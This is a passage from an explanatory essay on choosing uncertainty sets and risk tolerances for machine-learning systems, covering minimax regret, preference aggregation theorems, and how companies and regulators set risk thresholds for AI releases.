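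People can also be cautious about the wrong risks. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggests that investors worry too much about bets on which both sides are equally ignorant, and too little about bets on which the other side knows more. A similar mistake in machine learning would be to choose a very large uncertainty set for the weather but test against attackers who get only one attempt.

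### Opponents with aims and costs of their own

A worst-case calculation assumes the attacker wants only to maximise the defender's loss. Most attackers want something for themselves, such as money or information, and their attacks take time.

| Attack | Company's loss | Attacker's gain | Attacker's cost | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrecking the service | 11 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

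A company that plans for the largest possible loss blocks the second attack. A profit-seeking attacker then steals data, and the company loses 5. If the company blocks theft instead, no profitable attack remains and it loses nothing. Raising a profit-seeking attacker's costs also works, but deterrence has no effect on natural hazards such as dust settling on a lens.

The better answer depends on knowing what the attacker wants. Suppose a share $v$ of attackers are vandals, who care only about wrecking the service, and each attacker gives up if the company blocks their preferred attack. Blocking theft leaves an expected loss of $11v$ per attacker, and blocking vandalism leaves $5(1-v)$. A company with a single prior over attackers blocks theft if it puts $v$ below 5/16, or about 31%.

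If the evidence allows any share from 10% to 50%, the original dispute returns. At the midpoint of 30%, blocking theft costs 3.3 and blocking vandalism costs 3.5, so the company should block theft. In the worst case, blocking theft costs 5.5 and blocking vandalism costs 4.5, so it should block vandalism. Game theory describes how each kind of attacker will respond, but not how common each kind is.

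Tossing a coin between A and A′ for each request keeps the worst expected loss at 6 only if the attacker must choose the request before the toss. An attacker who can see which model is running, or can keep trying until the weaker one answers, can cause a loss of 11.

### Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret

Rejecting the worst-case rule does not commit a designer to one prior. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives a weight $\alpha$ to the worst case and the rest to the best case. For losses, the score is

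$$\alpha \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X] + (1 - \alpha) \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

This $\alpha$ is a weight, whereas in CVaR it is a fraction of cases. If the tenth type's share lies between 5% and 25%, A's expected loss lies between 1.5 and 3.5. A therefore scores $1.5 + 2\alpha$ and ties with B at $\alpha = 0.75$.

The rule uses only the two ends of the range. In Nehring's wager, it ranks any one faith above a secular life whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.9, however many rival faiths there are. (Nehring gives the limit as 0.95, but the payoffs imply 0.9.) The rule also makes little sense against an attacker, since giving weight to the best case allows for the possibility that the attacker will send the requests the model handles best.

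Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. The regret of model $f$ under a distribution is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any available model $g$ achieves there. The rule picks the model with the smallest value of

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f)] - \min_{g} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(g)] \Big\}.$$

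If the choice is between A and B over the same range of shares, A's regret is largest at 25%, where A loses 3.5 and B loses 3. B's regret is largest at 5%, where B loses 3 and A loses 1.5.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, all shares from 5% to 25% equally likely | 2.5 | 3 | A |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 2.7 | 3 | A |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 3.3 | 3 | B |
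| Minimax regret | 0.5 | 1.5 | A |
| Worst case | 3.5 | 3 | B |

Minimax regret agrees with the single prior here because A and B tie when the tenth type's share is 20%, and the regret from choosing the worse model grows in proportion to the distance from 20%. A therefore has the smaller maximum regret whenever the midpoint of the range is below 20%. With two models and one unknown share, the rule involves no aversion to unknown odds.

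Regret is most useful when some cases are hard for every model. Suppose the company must choose between A, which loses 1 on nine types and 11 on the tenth, and J, which loses 5 on the nine and 10.9 on the tenth. If any mix of types is possible, J has the lower worst-case loss, but choosing it adds four units of loss on each of nine types to reduce the loss on the tenth by 0.1. A's largest regret is 0.1 and J's is 4, so minimax regret selects A. Choosing J would be defensible only if losses became disastrous somewhere between 10.9 and 11.

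Agarwal and Zhang (2022) brought this idea to machine learning in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They showed that ordinary distributionally robust training does not guarantee low regret on every test distribution, because it can concentrate on distributions where no model does well. Their method instead minimizes the largest regret, and under suitable conditions it keeps regret low on all the distributions in the set. But the designer has to estimate how well the best model could do on each distribution, which ordinary robust training does not require.

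Regret also depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a specialist, model K, is added that loses nothing on the tenth type and 20 on each of the others. The best achievable loss on the tenth type drops to zero, so the largest regret becomes 11 for A, 10.9 for J and 19 for K. The rule now selects J instead of A, even though nobody would ship K. Nehring's defence of choices that depend on the other options might cover this case, since K shows that good performance on the tenth type is possible. An engineer who finds that unconvincing, because no single model combines K's strength with A's, would have to leave K out and explain why.

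## Who should set the budget and on whose behalf

Someone has to decide whether to include model K in the comparison, just as someone has to pick a radius, a smallest group to protect or a number of attack attempts. Often the engineer decides, because the number is set in a configuration file, but the engineer rarely suffers when the tenth type of request goes wrong. Managers, users, other people whom a failure could harm, and public authorities also have a claim to decide, and they would not all make the same choice.

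### An error threshold is a value judgement

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that even scientists can't avoid value judgments. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The usual significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%, according to a textbook Rudner quotes, became "established in practice without any rigid theoretical justification". The 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10 became standard in a similar way.

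*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) recommends that scientists instead report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A physician may want to give a polio vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian may want to give the same vaccine to a monkey. A laboratory that declares the batch safe sets one threshold for both uses, and a threshold strict enough for the physician's is too strict for the veterinarian's. If the laboratory reports a probability, each can weigh it against their own stakes. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that the objection was weighty.

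Jeffrey's advice suits worst-case testing fairly well. A tester can publish A's worst-case loss for every possible share of the tenth type, or the attack success rate for every number of attempts, and let each buyer decide what matters. Training makes it harder to leave that decision to the buyer. Once an engineer trains a network at 8/255, a content filter and a holiday album that use it get the same amount of caution. The company could train versions at several radii and let customers choose. Otherwise, its engineers make one choice for customers whose needs may differ as much as the physician's and the veterinarian's.

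Test reports also contain judgements that a reader can't undo. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a 1978 study in which rats received different doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven experts of 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took majority votes. Calling every borderline slide harmless may lead regulators to protect the public too little, while calling every one malignant may make industry pay for needless rules. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the two higher doses left visible liver damage on the slides.

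Red teams face borderline cases when an attack produces a half-useful answer. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 10 clear successes and 40 doubtful ones. The success rate is 1%, or 5% if the doubtful ones count, and a buyer who sees only one of these figures can't apply a different standard. Publishing both counts would help, although the testers would still have to decide which answers were doubtful.

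### Engineers and managers

Engineers know best what a given set covers and what is lost by using it, which is a good reason to let them choose the family of sets. They can see, for example, that a chi-square set will never select model C, or that the logs omit a type of request. Douglas holds that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable consequences of their errors, so engineers are also responsible for the size of the set. But technical knowledge doesn't give them the authority to accept harm on behalf of a patient.

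Managers can compare the cost of caution with other uses of the money, and the company can be sued or lose customers if the result is bad. However, the company may bear only part of the harm. Suppose it bears all the losses on the first nine types of request, because unhappy customers leave, but only a fifth of the losses on the tenth, because the rest fall on other people. It then counts A's loss of 11 on the tenth type as 2.2 and B's loss of 3 as 0.6.

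If every mix is possible, A's worst-case loss to the company is 2.2 and B's is 3. A has the lower worst-case loss for every uncertainty set that includes the nominal mix, because A's can't exceed 2.2 and B's can't fall below 2.76. The company can therefore choose a very large radius, describe itself as extremely cautious and still ship A. People should check whose losses the loss function includes before they argue about the size of the set.

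### One bet or a hundred

Users know their own stakes better than the company does, but they also see the decision differently. When a machine takes over a decision from a person, it may be unclear on whose behalf it acts, which Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the moral proxy problem. The machine could act for an individual user, who faces one choice, or for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of similar choices at once.

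In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can save one person for certain at one accident or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the certain rescue, and finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But the designer of an automated centre chooses a policy for many accidents. Over 100 independent cases, always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always taking the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that a system acting for individual users may need to be risk-averse, whereas one acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each decision.

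The two can disagree even if they have exactly the same attitude to risk. Suppose a bet wins 200 or loses 100 with equal chance, and both the user and the designer judge it by the average of the worst half of outcomes. For one bet this average is −100, so the user refuses. The total of 100 independent bets has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the worst half lies on average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so its average is

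$$5000 - 0.8 \times 1500 \approx 3800.$$

The designer accepts. The chance of losing money over the 100 bets is less than one in 2,000.

All of this depends on independence, which Thoma assumes explicitly. Copies of one model share their flaws. If a single coin toss settles all 100 bets, the total is either +20,000 or −10,000, and the worst-half average is −10,000, no better per bet than before. Even a weak connection matters. If any two bets have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total is

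$$150\sqrt{100\,(1 + 99\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ this is about 4,950, and the worst-half average falls from 3,800 to roughly 1,050. Adding more bets would not remove the shared part of the risk.

The same distinction applies to models A and B. If the tenth type makes up exactly 10% of requests and requests arrive independently, A's average loss over 10,000 requests will almost certainly be close to 2, since its standard deviation is only 0.03. A company that cares about the total has little reason to choose B, unless it objects to how the losses fall on particular people. But if the share could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, the same unknown share applies to all users, so adding more users doesn't average out the uncertainty, and A's mean loss could still be as high as 3.5. Looking at all users together therefore weakens the case for caution about known odds much more than the case for caution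 about an unknown mix of requests.

Thoma gives reasons to take the user's view anyway. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, so a company that respects those differences could let users adjust the setting. Users also live with the consequences, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases. If a designer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Thoma suggests that one attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

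On the other side, designers do determine thousands of outcomes, and a policy that suits each user separately can be almost certain to cause more deaths in total. Adjustable settings can also backfire when users affect each other. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that car owners might all choose selfish crash settings, even though they would all prefer that everyone chose considerate ones. Thoma doesn't say which side is right, but points out that a team has to decide whose view to take before it can state the decision problem.

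### When an AI agent acts for a user

The question arises in practice when an AI agent books travel or manages money. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two ways to design such an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits to get good results.

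Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate why the choice is needed with two diners, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and give themselves a 50% chance of getting a table there. One tries the fashionable restaurant and the other books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not serve both well. Human professions offer models for either design. A personal assistant largely follows the client's wishes, while a lawyer must also obey the profession's rules. The researchers add that reckless agents can expose developers to legal and moral liability, which gives developers their own reason to limit what users may choose.

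Copying the user's risk attitude seems right for the restaurant, where only the user bears the risk. It is harder to defend when an agent drives a car or runs a hospital's schedule, because the user would be accepting risks for other people. A developer could let users choose within a range and narrow it as more of the possible harm falls on others.

If no one chooses a model's risk attitude, users get whatever attitude training happened to produce. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the certain amount that language models treated as equivalent to a 50% chance of 20 tokens. For a fully risk-neutral chooser, that amount is 10. Among OpenAI's full-size models, it was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last counts as neutral on the study's scale. Many of the newest models treated choices as purely numerical, regardless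 of the money or goods at stake.

Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to context, but its answers depended more on how the researchers asked. Showing the certain amounts together instead of separately moved its answer by about 1.5 tokens but did not change the answers of three other leading models. The bets had known, even odds, so the results reveal little about how an agent handles unknown odds or rare disasters. But they suggest that a cautious person who delegates decisions to a recent model may get the attitude of a designer who looks only at totals.

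### Combining the views of people exposed to harm

People whom a system could harm have a strong claim to set its budget, particularly if they get none of its benefits. But even if they all dislike unknown odds, the company generally can't adopt that dislike on their behalf while also respecting everyone's wishes, as Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007) proved in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*.

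Suppose a company provides one assistant to two customers, Ines and Omar. Setting X gives Ines a loss of 0 and Omar a loss of 10, and setting Y does the reverse. The company could use X if a new law passes and Y if it doesn't. Neither customer has any idea how likely the law is to pass, so each judges this plan by its worst case, a loss of 10. Both would prefer that the company toss a fair coin between X and Y, because that gives each of them an expected loss of 5.

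But a company that weights them equally sees an average loss of 5 whether or not the law passes. It faces no ambiguity, so it finds the two plans equally good and fails to follow a preference that both customers hold. With unequal weights, other options produce the same conflict.

The general theorem has four conditions:

- Each person, and the group as a whole, can rank all options, using maxmin expected utility or one of a broad class of related rules.
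- Everyone, including the group, follows ordinary expected utility when an option offers the same prospect in every state of the world.
- For each person, there are two such options that this person ranks differently and everyone else finds equally good.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.

The group's score must then be a weighted sum of the individual scores. If two or more people have positive weight, all of them must be neutral toward ambiguity, so someone who is averse to ambiguity either dictates the group's ranking or has no influence on it. This holds even if everyone has the same uncertainty set.

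Replacing the hard set with penalties or the smooth model doesn't help, because *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) covers those rules too. With similarly diverse tastes and a slightly stronger unanimity condition, a group can combine its members' preferences only if everyone maximises expected utility under the same single distribution.

The conflict disappears if people want the same outcomes. Gajdos and colleagues show that a weighted average works when everyone ranks prospects with known odds the same way and they differ only over uncertain events. Engineers who agree on the losses meet this condition. If three engineers allow the tenth type's share to reach 14%, 16% and 36%, A's worst-case losses are 2.4, 2.6 and 4.6. The equally weighted average is 3.2, so the team ships B, although two of the three would ship A.

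A group could also score each option by the result for whoever does worst, but this involves a judgement about fairness, as worst-group training does. Or it could add up everyone's worst-case losses. The company would then choose the coin, as Ines and Omar wish, but it would be rejecting the other plan even though it considers that plan's result just as good whether or not the law passes.

Some theorems reach more hopeful results by changing the assumptions about individuals. In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) assume that each person maximises expected utility under a single distribution and that only the group uses the maxmin rule. The group must respect unanimity about prospects with known odds and about which events are more likely. It does so exactly when its utility is a weighted average of individual utilities and every distribution in its set is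 a weighted average of individual distributions. The group therefore adds no ambiguity beyond what people disagree about, as the paper puts it.

Suppose three managers put the tenth type's share at 5%, 10% and 30%. The theorem allows any range within 5% to 30%. If the group uses the whole range, A's worst-case loss is 4 and the group chooses B. If it uses only the simple average, 15%, A's loss is 2.5 and it chooses A. Both options respect all three managers' estimates, so the company still has to decide how cautious to be.

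In 2016, Danan and colleagues proved related results for people who consider several distributions, prefer an option only if it is at least as good under all of them, and otherwise withhold judgement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) restate the conditions in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. If tastes are diverse in the same sense as before and the group follows every unanimous preference, its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its set of distributions must lie inside the overlap of the sets of everyone with positive weight. If one person's range is 5% to 15% and another's is 12% to 25%, and both have positive weight, the group's range must lie within 12% to 15%. If their ranges didn't overlap, the group would have to give at least one of them zero weight.

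Requiring decisions to follow every unanimous view may be too demanding, because people can agree for incompatible reasons. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, a reform would give Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and the reverse for Bob. Both think the chance of each state is between 20% and 80%. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, since some odds in that range make the reform attractive to Ann and others make it attractive to Bob. But the odds that favor Ann are the opposite of those that favor Bob, and together they lose 40 in either state.

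Danan and colleagues therefore also considered groups that follow a unanimous preference only when members' tastes about the outcomes don't conflict. The group's set may then lie anywhere within the combined range, 5% to 25% in the example. Kurata and Nakamura add that, again only where tastes don't conflict, if no member is willing to call one option at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. This prevents the group from discarding the 12% to 15% range that both people consider possible.

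If the group applies the worst-case rule, A's score can be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, depending on how much of the range beyond the overlap the group includes. The theorems can rule out some sets, but someone still has to choose between A and B.

### Levels that public authorities set

A public authority has a mandate to set the budget that neither a company nor a mathematician has. It can also impose the same budget on all competitors, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance for advanced AI through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other dangerous industries.

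According to Campos and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows catastrophic failures less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying without pause would take about 114,000 years to reach that total. But the designer considers the whole fleet, and 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would reach it in about 33 years.

Nuclear regulators have instead compared the risk from a plant with the risks people already face. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. This limit is based on the exposed people's own risks, but they didn't choose the percentage.

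Banking comes closest to setting an uncertainty set by rule. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, bases its capital standard for trading losses on expected shortfall at 97.5%. Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, here with $\alpha = 0.025$, so the corresponding set allows every distribution with

$$\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)} \le \frac{1}{0.025} = 40.$$

A loss with a 1% chance under the bank's model can have up to a 40% chance in this set. The committee previously used value-at-risk at 99%. For bell-shaped losses the two measures are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, but expected shortfall also depends on how large the losses beyond the threshold are. At the same level, model A would score 11 and the engineer would ship B.

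The authority sets the cap, but a bank that uses its own model supplies $P$. As with any CVaR set, an event with zero probability under $P$ has zero probability under every distribution in the set. Supervisors therefore also require banks to calibrate to a period of market stress and to compare their forecasts with actual losses. If an AI regulator fixed only $\alpha$, companies could lower their scores by choosing a convenient nominal distribution.

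### Who sets the level for AI

Companies still make most of these choices for AI. In February 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no developer explicitly stated a risk tolerance of the kind other industries use. Developers set one implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and outsiders could hardly tell what it was.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before the company releases a highly capable model, but it doesn't specify an acceptable probability. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets a numerical limit, allowing release only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, but doesn't derive that limit from a tolerated level of harm.

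The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes this reasoning more explicit. Companies that sign it must define criteria for accepting each systemic risk, usually as measurable tiers of capability, and allow a safety margin for errors in their assessments. They must also justify these choices to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't set a common acceptable probability of harm, so two companies could accept different probabilities and both comply.

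California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. It defines such risks partly by size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Like the EU code, it lets each company decide what probability is acceptable. Under either set of rules, an outside auditor could check whether a company followed its own criteria, but not whether anyone else would accept them.

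### From a stated tolerance to a test threshold

Campos and colleagues turn a tolerance such as "no more than a 1% chance a year" into two measurable thresholds, so that testers know when to stop a release. Developers first describe, stage by stage, how a model could contribute to a harm, and experts estimate the probability of each stage. One threshold applies to a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model could be, for instance by its score on a set of hacking tasks. The other applies to a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by the share of attacks they stop. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, or the company has to put development on hold.

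Suppose $N$ groups a year try to misuse a model, each has a probability $p$ of causing the harm if the safeguards fail, and the safeguards stop a fraction $c$ of the groups. The expected number of successes is an upper limit on the chance of at least one, so a tolerance of $T$ is safe if

$$N\,p\,(1-c) \le T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \ge 1 - \frac{T}{Np}.$$

With 20 groups and a tolerance of 1%, the result depends on the model's ability:

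| Score on the hacking tasks | Experts' estimate of $p$ | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 60% | 5% | 99% |

Testers can then work out how many failed attacks they need, as in the earlier red-teaming calculation. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to connect scores with real events. For example, experts might say which tasks a model would have to solve to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company.

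But experts will rarely agree on a single value of $p$. If they put it between 2% and 10% for the stronger model, the share of groups that the safeguards must stop ranges from 97.5% to 99.5%. Whoever picks a figure from that range is again choosing an uncertainty set. An authority that fixes $T$ at 1% but lets the company choose $p$ has therefore only partly decided how cautious to be.

When the severity of a harm is hard to express as a number, Campos and colleagues propose limiting the probability of a described scenario, such as a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They want developers, until regulators act, to state their tolerances openly, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They also want a named person to be responsible for each risk, the board to oversee senior managers' decisions,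 and an independent audit team to challenge them.

### What the written record should contain

Rudner thought scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements rather than pretending to make none. The earlier record for the assistant listed the evidence (5% to 25%) separately from the fraction of it that the team used (0.8). If a hospital now wants the assistant to answer questions about medicine doses, the team should also record who made the choice and for whom.

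| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who chose, and who can overrule them | The hospital's safety committee; the hospital's board |
| Whose losses count | Staff who use the assistant, and their patients |
| One user or all users | All users, because a change in the mix would affect everyone at once |
| Tolerated harm, and who set it | A worst-case loss of 3.1, set by the committee after consulting a patients' group |
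| Options compared | A and B; K left out because it fails on nine of the ten types |
| Borderline cases | Testers counted vague dosage advice as a failure, and list those cases separately |
| Known shared flaws | Every copy of A fails on the tenth type |
| Decision, and what would change it | Ship B; A would have the lower worst-case loss if the team used less than two thirds of the range |
| Disagreement | One pharmacist wanted to use the full range |
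| When to review | New logs, a serious incident, or a new group of users |

The company's engineers can fill in most of the technical entries, but they shouldn't decide alone how much harm to tolerate. The entry on what would change the decision is especially useful to outsiders. Members of a patients' group can say whether the hospital should prepare for two thirds of what is consistent with the logs or for all of it, even though they may have no opinion about a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.044.
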